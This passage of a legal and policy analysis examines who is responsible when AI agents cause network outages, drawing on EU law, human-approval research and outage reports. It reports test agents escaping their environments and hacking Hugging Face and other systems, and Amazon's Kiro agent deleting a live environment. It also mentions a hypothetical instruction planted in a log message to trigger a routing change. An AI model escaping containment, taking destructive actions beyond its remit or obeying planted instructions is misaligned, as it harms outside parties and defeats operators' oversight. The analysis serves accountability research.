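These decisions carry over only partly to network outages. Reed and colleagues distinguish rules that require an outcome from rules that require care. The GDPR mostly requires outcomes, so the reason for a failure hardly matters, at least in theory. Article 21 of NIS2, with its test of proportionality, imposes a duty of care. The operator can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, but it can argue that it chose, limited and supervised the agent sensibly.

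A regulator then has to decide how well an agent ought to perform. Reed and colleagues suggest it should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They point to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". For the 02:10 change, the regulator could show experienced network engineers the same logs and ask whether a competent colleague would have picked the same router.

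This test is workable for a single decision, but it can mislead about the system as a whole. An agent might make fewer mistakes than human engineers and still make some that no engineer would. It might also repeat one mistake at every site where it runs. A regulator would want the agent's overall record as well as an assessment of the one bad change.

### Who pays for the damage

A NIS2 fine goes to the state, so customers who want to recover their losses have to rely on product liability law, their contracts or a negligence claim.

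The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software, including cloud software, as a product, so an agent vendor is a manufacturer. An operator that writes an agent for its own use can be one too, although the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover that agent.

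The directive also deals with hosted models more clearly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Its definition of a "component" includes digital services that a product needs in order to work, which covers the agent's model. If the model made the agent defective, an injured person could claim against the model provider as well as the vendor, and could recover the full amount from either. The two companies would then have to divide the cost between themselves.

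But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. Nannini and colleagues illustrate the directive with a financial agent that relies on stale data and loses a client's money, but this example looks doubtful because the loss is purely financial. Most of the harm from the 02:10 change was lost time and lost business, which the directive doesn't cover either.

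| Loss | Route to compensation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A company's lost sales while its cloud service was down | Contract with the operator | A small credit on the bill |
| The operator's refunds and overtime | Contract with the agent vendor | Payment up to a cap |
| A private customer's photos, if the change had corrupted them | Product liability claim against the vendor or model provider | Compensation if the agent was defective |
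| An injury that worsened because nobody could call an ambulance | Product liability or negligence claim | Possible, but difficult to prove |

The injury claim is the most serious and the least certain. The claimant would have to show that the agent was defective, that the defect stopped the call, and that an ambulance would have made a difference. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Nannini and colleagues add that breaking the AI Act's accuracy requirements would be strong evidence of a defect, but this will seldom help the claimant because few network agents are high-risk under the Act.

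Under the directive's recitals, a device that depends on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. The maker of a fall alarm that silently stopped working at 02:10 might therefore be liable even if the operator and the vendor were not.

An agent installed before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A later update can bring the agent under the new rules if the update is a substantial modification. Replacing the language model might qualify, but no court has ruled on this yet.

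Negligence claims remain a matter of national law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made them easier. Courts could have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output in some cases, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal has a limited effect on claims involving network agents, since the disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems and claimants would still have had to establish fault. The inquiry remains fairly traditional. As Reed and colleagues explain, responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failure depends on what the defendant could foresee and what precautions it took.

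When a failure affects another company, the contract between them usually determines who bears the loss. Suppose a business pays €2,000 a month for the cloud service, and its contract grants a 10% credit when monthly availability falls below 99.9%. An outage of 75 minutes reduces availability for a 30-day month to 99.83%, so the business receives €200, even if it lost €30,000 in sales. The operator's own claim against the vendor may also be limited. If the outage cost the operator €4 million and the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees of €600,000, the operator bears at least €3.4 million.

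Companies can't use such liability caps against people with a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Many European legal systems also refuse to enforce them after deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, so a customer with large losses might argue that giving an agent unlimited write access was gross negligence. Insurance may not cover the remaining losses. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis that found traditional insurers adopting broad AI exclusions, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks that they can estimate.

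### Who could have prevented it

Suppose the agent chose the wrong router because two routers had nearly identical names. The model provider may have known that its model sometimes confuses similar identifiers, the vendor knew that the agent selects routers by name, and the operator knew that its network had two such names. Any one of them could have prevented the outage if it had also known the other two facts. Reed and colleagues use this kind of divided knowledge to argue, drawing on earlier work by Fraser and Suzor, that a company can properly account for a failure only if it had both the knowledge and the control to prevent it.

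Reed and colleagues would keep the operator mainly responsible and bring its suppliers under regulation too. They offer two models from British finance. In the first, the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource to obtain certain promises from their suppliers, such as disclosure of problems and access for auditors. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A telecom regulator could do the same for agents. In the second, the regime for "critical third parties", the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system. That supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. The proposal seems to run against the interest of Microsoft, a large AI supplier that funded the research.

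*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is more critical of existing law. It describes a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or responsibility for them. It finds that the AI Act assigns duties by role but relies on each company passing enough information to the next. The vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, but the Act doesn't clearly require the operator to put those measures into practice. Companies that supply the tools an agent calls, such as the inventory holding the router names, may have no direct duties.

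*Regulating AI Agents* concentrates on agents that are high-risk and run on the most capable class of models. Most network agents aren't high-risk, so even the imperfect duties the paper criticises don't apply to them. For example, under the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, if an operator changes an agent's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the original vendor must hand over documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. An operator that uses a repair agent as the vendor intended has no such right. The vendor can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its product must not be adapted for high-risk use.

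Nannini and colleagues propose that each vendor draw up an exhaustive inventory of what its agent can do to the outside world, which data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. When several companies assemble an agent, each must check whether its contribution has made it the legal provider. A network operator could use the inventory to work out what the agent might break.

### The case for leaving responsibility with the operator

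All three papers call for suppliers to do more. One could reply that the law already puts responsibility in the right place, with the operator, who decides whether to use an agent, which routers it may touch and whether an engineer must approve its changes. A hard limit confining the agent to the router named in the alarm would have stopped the 02:10 change, whatever was wrong with the model. Holding one company responsible also means the regulator can pursue a single party instead of four that blame one another. Operators facing fines of €60 million have a strong reason to demand better information from suppliers or buy from someone else. BT's fine and the Dutch tax case suggest that regulators can apply this approach without a special law on agents.

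This argument is convincing on penalties. Fining the vendor as well would add little if the operator could have contained the error with an ordinary safeguard. Even Reed and colleagues accept that the operator must remain the main party.

It works less well for prevention. Small operators still lack bargaining power, and liability caps protect suppliers from most of the cost of their mistakes. The operator also has no particular reason to warn its competitors, so the same confusion between router names could cause outages at three other companies. Responsibility under NIS2 isn't strict either, so if the operator behaved sensibly and its contract protects the vendor, the customers bear the losses.

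The problem is mainly a lack of information, so making every company in the chain liable would be a drastic remedy. A narrower duty might be enough, requiring suppliers to pass known failure modes down the chain and operators to report failures back up it. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulation will have to require far more information sharing than it does now. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest using a central body, such as the EU's AI Office, to pool the information that regulators already collect. That office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them work on enforcement or safety.

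### What an engineer's approval adds

The obvious way to make a person accountable for each change is to require an engineer to approve it. This mainly affects the engineer, whose name is now on the record, because under NIS2 the company answers for its measures either way. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

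Workload partly determines whether the engineer could have prevented the failure. Suppose the agent proposes 120 changes in an eight-hour night shift, and properly checking the logs for each one takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, so the engineer can give most proposals only a glance.

People who face many similar prompts tend to stop reading them. Van der Sijs and colleagues' *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so the doctors were often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an alert that matters. Evidence from AI agents points in a similar direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it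 act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. A programmer can usually discard bad code, but a network engineer may interrupt a routing change too late to prevent harm.

Speed is the other common objection. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a "governance latency gap", in which a power grid under attack may need to isolate a substation within milliseconds, while human authorisation takes minutes or longer. The paper concludes that accountability has to move from the moment of action to the design of the system and the limits set in advance. Its scenario is stylised and concerns defence against attacks.

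The objection that human approval causes delay is weaker for repairs. If a link is losing some packets, a ten-minute check prolongs a minor fault, but skipping it risks a 75-minute outage. People can also be slow to respond once something has gone wrong. At BT, 69 minutes passed between the start of the disruption and the failed switch to the backup platform. Approval before a change is therefore worth more than a right to intervene afterwards, at least where waiting is safe.

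Approval is most likely to work when engineers see only a few proposals and each one matters. They would need the underlying measurements as well as the agent's summary, enough time to read them, and the authority to refuse without justifying the delay. An operator could test the review by occasionally inserting deliberately faulty proposals and counting how many the engineers catch. If they approve most of them, the approval step adds little beyond a signature.

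### Singapore's framework, and who signs for the agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released guidance on these problems, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to all sectors. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to act responsibly.

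The framework recommends explicitly dividing responsibilities among teams inside the organisation and between the organisation and its suppliers. It reserves human approval for important steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because reviewers may come to trust the system too much, it also calls for training and for checks on whether the oversight works. The organisation that deploys the agent remains legally responsible even if it complies with the framework. The framework gives network operators a sensible way to organise the work, but it doesn't specify which routing changes are high-stakes or give customers any new legal claim.

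The framework also recommends giving agents identities that lead back to an accountable person or department. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the lack of such a link on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts, which made it hard to trace who was responsible for what. An operator has far fewer agents, but the same problem arises if several share one account.

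Nannini and colleagues would go beyond giving the agent a separate identity. The agent would receive credentials only for its next action, and the system would authorise each action individually. At 02:10, the agent would have had to request access to one named router, and the system could have blocked the request if that router didn't match the one in the alarm. The log would also show which actions a person initiated and which the agent initiated.

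Logs need to record what the agent read, which tools it called and what those tools returned. The model's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute because, as Reed and colleagues note, it can be plausible without being true. They also point out that companies have an incentive to monitor little, since detailed monitoring produces evidence that they knew of a problem, and without it they can plead ignorance. Regulators can counter this by making logs compulsory and treating gaps in them as a failing in their own right.

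A named officer would complete the chain of accountability. NIS2 makes the whole board responsible, which can mean that no single director feels responsible for the agent. British financial regulation goes further and makes senior managers personally answerable for their areas. If a telecom operator did the same, one person would sign the list of what the agent may change, review it after each incident and have the power to switch the agent off. That officer would have chosen the permissions that allowed the 02:10 change, though not the change itself, and a regulator could reasonably ask why those permissions were granted. The officer would need real authority over budgets and suppliers to avoid becoming another liability sponge.

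### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had both trained the model and run the agents, so responsibility hardly needs to be divided between supplier and user. The legal dispute is about whether the company should have foreseen the attack and whether the AI Act applies to tests.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claim. The state's reasoning matters to network operators because negligence law also depends on foreseeability. After a widely reported case of agents acting outside their limits, an operator will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected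 its own agent to do so.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

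The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an attack on another company's live platform took place in the real world. The companies could answer that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to leave the test environment. The outcome may also depend on whether the model was already on sale in some form. Under the companies' reading, an experiment that damaged outsiders would be as exempt as one that stayed contained, which would be a strange result.

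The exemption gives network operators little protection, however the dispute ends, because NIS2 has no equivalent for experiments. If an operator is testing an agent and it causes an outage on the live network, the operator must deal with that outage like any other, and report it if it is significant.

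## Outages caused by automation and by AI agents

No telecom operator appears to have published a report on an outage caused by its own AI agent. The few documented cases come from Amazon, which disputes what they show. The evidence on conventional automation and change management is much better, and it is relevant because agents change live networks through the same routers, approval steps and recovery tools as engineers and scripts.

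### Rogers, AT&T and AWS

Three reports each describe in detail a large outage that involved no AI agent. Xona Partners, a consultancy, examined the failure at Rogers, a Canadian network operator, in *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The FCC, the American regulator, investigated the outage on AT&T's mobile network in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, described its own failure in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

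| Outage | Trigger | Duration | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 8 July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter from router settings | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers |
| AT&T Mobility, 22 February 2024 | An employee added wrongly configured equipment | At least 12 hours | All voice and 5G data users, with more than 125 million devices |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Two copies of an automated program interfered with each other | About 14.5 hours | AWS gave no count |

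During the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to the core of Rogers' network, staff tidying up the settings of some routers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. An overload limit on the core routers could have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one. Mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core, so both failed at once, and customers could not call 9-1-1.

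Rogers initially rated the whole upgrade as high risk. Its risk assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had gone well. The low rating meant that the change needed no extra scrutiny, higher approval or laboratory test. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms, which call for close scrutiny of any change to such a filter. The algorithm in effect treated the phases as repetitions of one task, although success in the first five was weak evidence about the sixth. An operator could make the same mistake with an AI agent by removing the approval gate after a few hundred good changes, without checking whether the next change is similar.

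Recovery was slow because Rogers engineers depended on the network they were trying to repair. Their management network ran over the failed core, and they used Rogers phones to talk to one another. The company had to send staff to remote sites and distribute SIM cards from rival operators so that staff could communicate. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, partly because staff had made several changes that night and could not tell which one to undo.

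Rogers has since protected its core routers against overload, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. It also replaced the risk algorithm, added laboratory tests and improved automatic rollback. It decided to give its mobile network its own core, but that work was still under way in July 2024. The CRTC, the Canadian regulator, told Rogers in a letter (*Telecom*, 2024) that the measures it took dealt with the cause of the outage.

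An AT&T employee misconfigured a piece of equipment, and another loaded the change onto the live network at 2:42 a.m. Company procedures required a peer review, but nobody had done one, and nothing in AT&T's systems stopped the second employee from going ahead. Laboratory tests had also missed the fault. Three minutes later, the network automatically entered a protective mode that disconnected every device to keep the error from spreading. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and over 25,000 calls to emergency centres.

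Engineers took almost two hours to undo the change, but service did not return to normal for roughly another ten. Millions of phones tried to register with the network at once and overwhelmed the systems that handle registration. An agent that checked only whether its rollback had succeeded would have marked the incident resolved roughly ten hours before service recovered.

Within 48 hours, AT&T had searched its network for equipment lacking the control that would have contained the error, and had added the control where it was missing. Its procedures now block maintenance work until someone confirms that the required peer reviews are done. The FCC bureau that investigated the outage referred the case to the agency's enforcement staff. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the bureau concluded that established best practices, all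 about a decade old or older, would probably have prevented or reduced the outage.

### How automation deleted a live AWS record

The AWS outage is closer to one an agent might cause, because no person made a change that night. Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other software finds by looking up its name in the domain name system. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of these name records for DynamoDB, so it automates their upkeep. One program regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program apply the plans.

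The plan numbers in this account are invented. Copy A picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and then got stuck retrying its updates. Meanwhile, copy B applied plan 110 everywhere and began deleting plans that were many generations old. Around then, copy A wrote plan 100 over plan 110, relying on its outdated check. Copy B then deleted plan 100 as obsolete, although it had just become the live plan. This left DynamoDB's main record for the region empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

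AWS engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records in a little over two and a half hours. The rest of the outage came from other automated systems that had trouble recovering. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them, fell behind and stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because newly started servers had not yet received their network settings. The outage affected many people beyond Amazon's own customers. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

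AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the timing error and add protection against wrong plans. It also said it would add tests of the server recovery process and limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

AI agents face the same timing problem. While an agent is choosing a repair, an engineer or another agent may change the same router. The software that carries out the agent's commands should check the router's state again immediately before writing to it, and reject the command if anything relevant has changed.

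A cleanup program also caused an outage at Cloudflare, a content delivery company. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic) traces it to a change in how the company manages customers' own internet addresses. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the program was meant to remove unused address blocks but treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those in the service, before engineers reversed the change. The disruption lasted six hours. Cloudflare promised better monitoring for unusually widespread changes, among other measures. A hard limit on how many blocks one program can withdraw would go further and would work equally well on a script or an agent.

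### The Kiro interruption

The best-known case involving an agent is much smaller. In December 2025, AWS lost Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

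According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which a change of this kind would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also said the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to The Decoder, Amazon added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

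Amazon and the Financial Times' sources disagree about whether to call the AI tool or the overly broad permissions the cause, but neither disputes that the tool was involved or that the permissions were too broad. The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose to delete a system that customers were using. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted it, though most would probably have looked for a less drastic repair first.

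Amazon's explanation would also give a European operator little protection. Article 21 of NIS2 requires operators to manage access control, so faulty access settings would be the operator's responsibility. If the system had been a critical part of a British telecom network, the rule that a second person must approve significant changes might well have stopped the deletion.

The evidence for a second AWS incident is weaker. Several employees told the Financial Times about an outage involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee described both outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both of Amazon's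 statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system, but it is hard to assess without a date, a duration or a named service.

Public databases add less independent evidence than they seem to. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the Kiro case. Its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), has an AI-generated summary in which Kiro made "unauthorized changes". Neither side's account supports that description. The Financial Times' sources said the engineers allowed the changes, and Amazon said the permissions were wider than they should have been. The entry is based on the same news story, so it does not independently confirm what happened.

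### Wrong advice from an outdated page

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. A briefing note for an internal meeting referred to a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' account in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

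Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems, which had let an engineer's error spread too far. It also denied that AWS was involved or that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Amazon did not identify in its statement which outage began with the bad advice.

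This is the clearest admission by an operator that an AI tool contributed to an outage, but the tool only gave advice. An approval gate might not have helped, because a person was already making the decision. The engineer needed a way to see that the advice came from an old page. Network agents also read inventories and manuals that go out of date, so operators could have agents cite each document they relied on and when it was last updated.

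The deleted line may show that Amazon's engineers saw a wider pattern than the company later admitted, or it may have been removed because someone checked an early draft and found the line wrong. Amazon's public explanation covers one week of outages, but Fortune reported that the trend in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025.

| Case | What the AI tool did | Source of the evidence | How strong is the link to an agent's action? |
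|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated a live environment | Four unnamed people; Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved | Fairly strong for the action, disputed for the underlying cause |
| Amazon Q Developer, no date given | Worked on an issue without intervention | Unnamed employees; Amazon denies any effect on customers | Weak |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Gave an engineer wrong advice | Amazon's own statement | Strong for the advice, but an engineer acted on it |
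| Other "AI-assisted" retail incidents | Unclear | A briefing note that someone later edited | Very weak |

None of these cases involved routing, and only the two AWS incidents involved a cloud operator. The lack of telecom cases is only slightly reassuring, because most telecom agents still recommend actions instead of carrying them out and so have had few chances to cause an outage. Operators also have little reason to publish a failure that regulators treat as confidential. Amazon's cases became public because employees talked to a newspaper, and Amazon published its explanations in reply.

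### The outages of November 2026

After a series of failures at large American organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026, many people suspected AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, written for the Associated Press. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, add details.

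| Organisation | Date | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 November (accounts differ) | Email and other workplace services failed for about a day | A server update, an older software bug and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Flights across the US stayed on the ground for more than four hours | A flood of network traffic that destabilised older equipment |
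| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Customers' transactions were late | An internal software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare were temporarily unavailable | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | An internal network for classified information went offline | A problem during scheduled routine maintenance |

The Microsoft and FAA failures were the largest. Deutscher reports that the Microsoft failure left 450 million people without email and that the FAA failure led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. She traces the FAA failure to a router at a site in Arkansas. L3Harris, an FAA contractor, said that two types of router were incompatible, according to a headline quoted by Haranas. This could fit the FAA's own explanation, since incompatible routers can flood each other with traffic, but neither explanation is detailed enough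 to confirm it.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that malicious actors had caused them. Microsoft and the affected companies also found no sign of a cyberattack. None of them said in these statements whether any of the organisations had AI agents working on their systems. Only Microsoft addressed this, saying that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The others have blamed bugs, updates, traffic and maintenance without saying who or what made the changes.

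The week was also less unusual than it felt. The past 30 days contained only three major outages, compared with a typical five, according to figures an analyst gave Walker. But several well-known services failed close together after a fairly quiet few weeks, and Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week of the past year.

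### Faster patching as a cause of outages

Some officials and engineers think AI contributes to outages indirectly. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and attackers can use similar models to exploit them, so companies install more patches and do so sooner. A team that used to have a month to test a patch may now have a few days, which makes it more likely to miss a conflict with an older system.

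The NSA outage is the best evidence for this argument. In October, after AI helped find widespread vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" after patching. His explanation fits the agency's reference to routine maintenance, but neither is a technical report.

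Clayton went further and linked the other outages to patching "on much larger scale" than before. The published causes only partly support this. Microsoft's bug was in a network fix that it began installing over the summer, but the company has not said what the fix was for. A hurried security patch may or may not have led to the flood of traffic at the FAA and the software bug at JPMorgan. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. She described them as cascading failures, in which one overloaded part pushes its load onto the next, and said such failures had happened in the industry for decades.

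Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested instead that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. Nobody has published evidence for this in these cases, but it is plausible in general, because engineers who produce code faster with AI also give reviewers more to check. David Woods, an engineering professor, told Walker that organisations were cutting out tests and cross-checks as they tried to run complex systems faster and more cheaply.

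Neither argument is about an agent breaking a network. According to Clayton, AI helped to find a weakness at the NSA, staff patched the affected systems, and some systems failed to restart. This didn't require an AI agent with access to the network, so limiting an agent's permissions would not have prevented it, but installing the patch on a few machines first might have. In the 02:10 case, however, the agent itself chose and made the change.

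The two risks would combine if an operator let an agent install urgent patches on live equipment without approval. None of the five organisations has said it does this. Counting their outages as agent failures would make agents look far more dangerous than the evidence supports and distract from the ordinary problem of testing patches quickly enough.

### What the official statistics count

EU telecom operators report their largest incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) appears to be the latest annual report, and ENISA does not seem to have published one for 2023. System failures have been the most frequent cause of these incidents for years, and malicious acts account for little of the disruption.

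ENISA measures harm in user hours (affected users multiplied by hours). The share of lost hours due to each cause can change greatly from one year to the next. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (2021) attributed 50% of 841 million lost user hours to system failures and 41% to human errors. For 2021, ENISA attributed 7% of 5,106 million to system failures and 90% to human errors.

System failures caused about 357 million lost user hours in 2021, only 15% less than in 2020. Their share of the total fell to 7% mainly because the time lost to human errors rose about 13-fold, from about 345 million to almost 4,600 million user hours. A few very large incidents are a likelier explanation for that rise than a sudden drop in engineers' competence. ENISA's running totals imply that countries reported 168 incidents in 2021, so one very large incident can dominate the year's total.

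The voice outage in the invented case comes to 25,000 user hours, while the average incident reported in 2021 came to about 30 million. Even dozens of agent-caused outages as small as the invented one would barely alter ENISA's totals, if they were reported to ENISA at all. ENISA's *Telecom Services Security Incidents 2019* (2020) warns that the incident reports do not give the full picture because they cover only the largest incidents.

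British figures cover many more incidents, but they can change sharply from year to year. In one recent year, telecom providers reported 616 incidents related to resilience, down from 1,518 the year before. Part of the fall probably comes from changes in what providers report, since networks are unlikely to have become more than twice as reliable in a year. Researchers would have to correct for such changes before looking for the effect of AI agents in these figures.

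The United States collects detailed outage reports but releases little from them. In its November 2024 notice, the FCC said recent outage data showed that changes to live networks needed careful preparation, and that missing peer reviews and management approvals had contributed to outages. The notice supports the lessons from AT&T, but it contains no counts or percentages to compare with the European ones.

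### Why agents do not appear in the figures

Finding out how often agents cause outages would require reading the individual reports, most of which are confidential. To protect information about networks, the FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential. In Britain, Ofcom refused a request to name the providers that had reported certain incidents, because the Communications Act 2003 restricts what it may disclose about a particular business. ENISA publishes anonymised and aggregated data. Even the Rogers report is public only as an executive summary, and in October 2024 CRTC staff were still handling a request to release parts that Rogers had designated confidential.

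Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report may show an attacker which routers matter most, and companies might report less candidly if competitors could read their reports. But publishing only the number of outages in which an AI agent made the change would not identify any operator or router.

The root-cause categories are a further obstacle. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (2024) sorts incidents into system failures, human errors, natural phenomena and malicious actions, but even conventional outages can be hard to place. At Rogers, staff deleted the filter, which looks like human error, but an algorithm had removed the checks on their work and the core routers lacked an overload limit. The AWS fault was a system failure, although people had written the faulty software.

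The choice of category is more arbitrary when an agent is involved. On Amazon's account, the Kiro interruption would count as human error because someone had set the permissions wrongly. On the Financial Times' account, it would fit better under system failure because the software chose a destructive action. For the 02:10 outage, the operator could select human error if an engineer had given the agent too much access, or system failure if it attributed the outage to the model. If an attacker had triggered the same routing command by planting an instruction in a log message, the outage would count as a malicious action. Outages caused by agents could therefore be spread across three of the four categories, and a rise in any of them could have many other explanations.

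Reclassifying old reports would solve this only if the operator had recorded who or what made the change. Investigators also tend to stop at the cause they can fix. AWS could correct its timing error, and Rogers could add an overload limit. But an operator that can't explain why a model chose the wrong router may just tighten the model's permissions and record the earlier permissions as the root cause.

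Even with a complete list of agent-caused outages, regulators would need to know how many changes agents, engineers and scripts had each made, and how risky those changes were, to judge whether agents are more dangerous. Ten outages in a million routine adjustments would be a very different record from ten in 500 routing repairs. Amazon has said it saw no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, but it did not publish the comparison.

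## Controlled tests of agents on network faults

Outage reports can't show how often agents make mistakes. In a controlled test, researchers choose the faults and know the right answer to each, so they can count the errors.

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes NIKA, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents diagnose network faults. The researchers build a network in software, with a separate container for each router and server, and send traffic through it. They then introduce a fault, such as a disabled port or incorrect routing settings. The agent receives a task and more than 30 tools for probing the network and reading its measurements. Software compares the agent's answer with the introduced fault and separately scores whether it detected a problem, named the faulty device and identified the cause.

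NIKA contains 640 incidents. In the first results, from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 model detected 89% of the problems in a sample of 150 incidents, but named the right device in only 69% and the right cause in 55%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between detecting a fault and locating it still matters for an agent with write access. In about a fifth of incidents, GPT-5 detected a problem but would have repaired the wrong device. The gap widened as the average network grew from 11 to 101 devices, because detection stayed fairly stable while locating the fault became harder.

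NIKA doesn't test repairs. Wang and colleagues explain that a benchmark would have to check whether a proposed repair is both correct and safe for the rest of the network.

### Agents against telecom engineers

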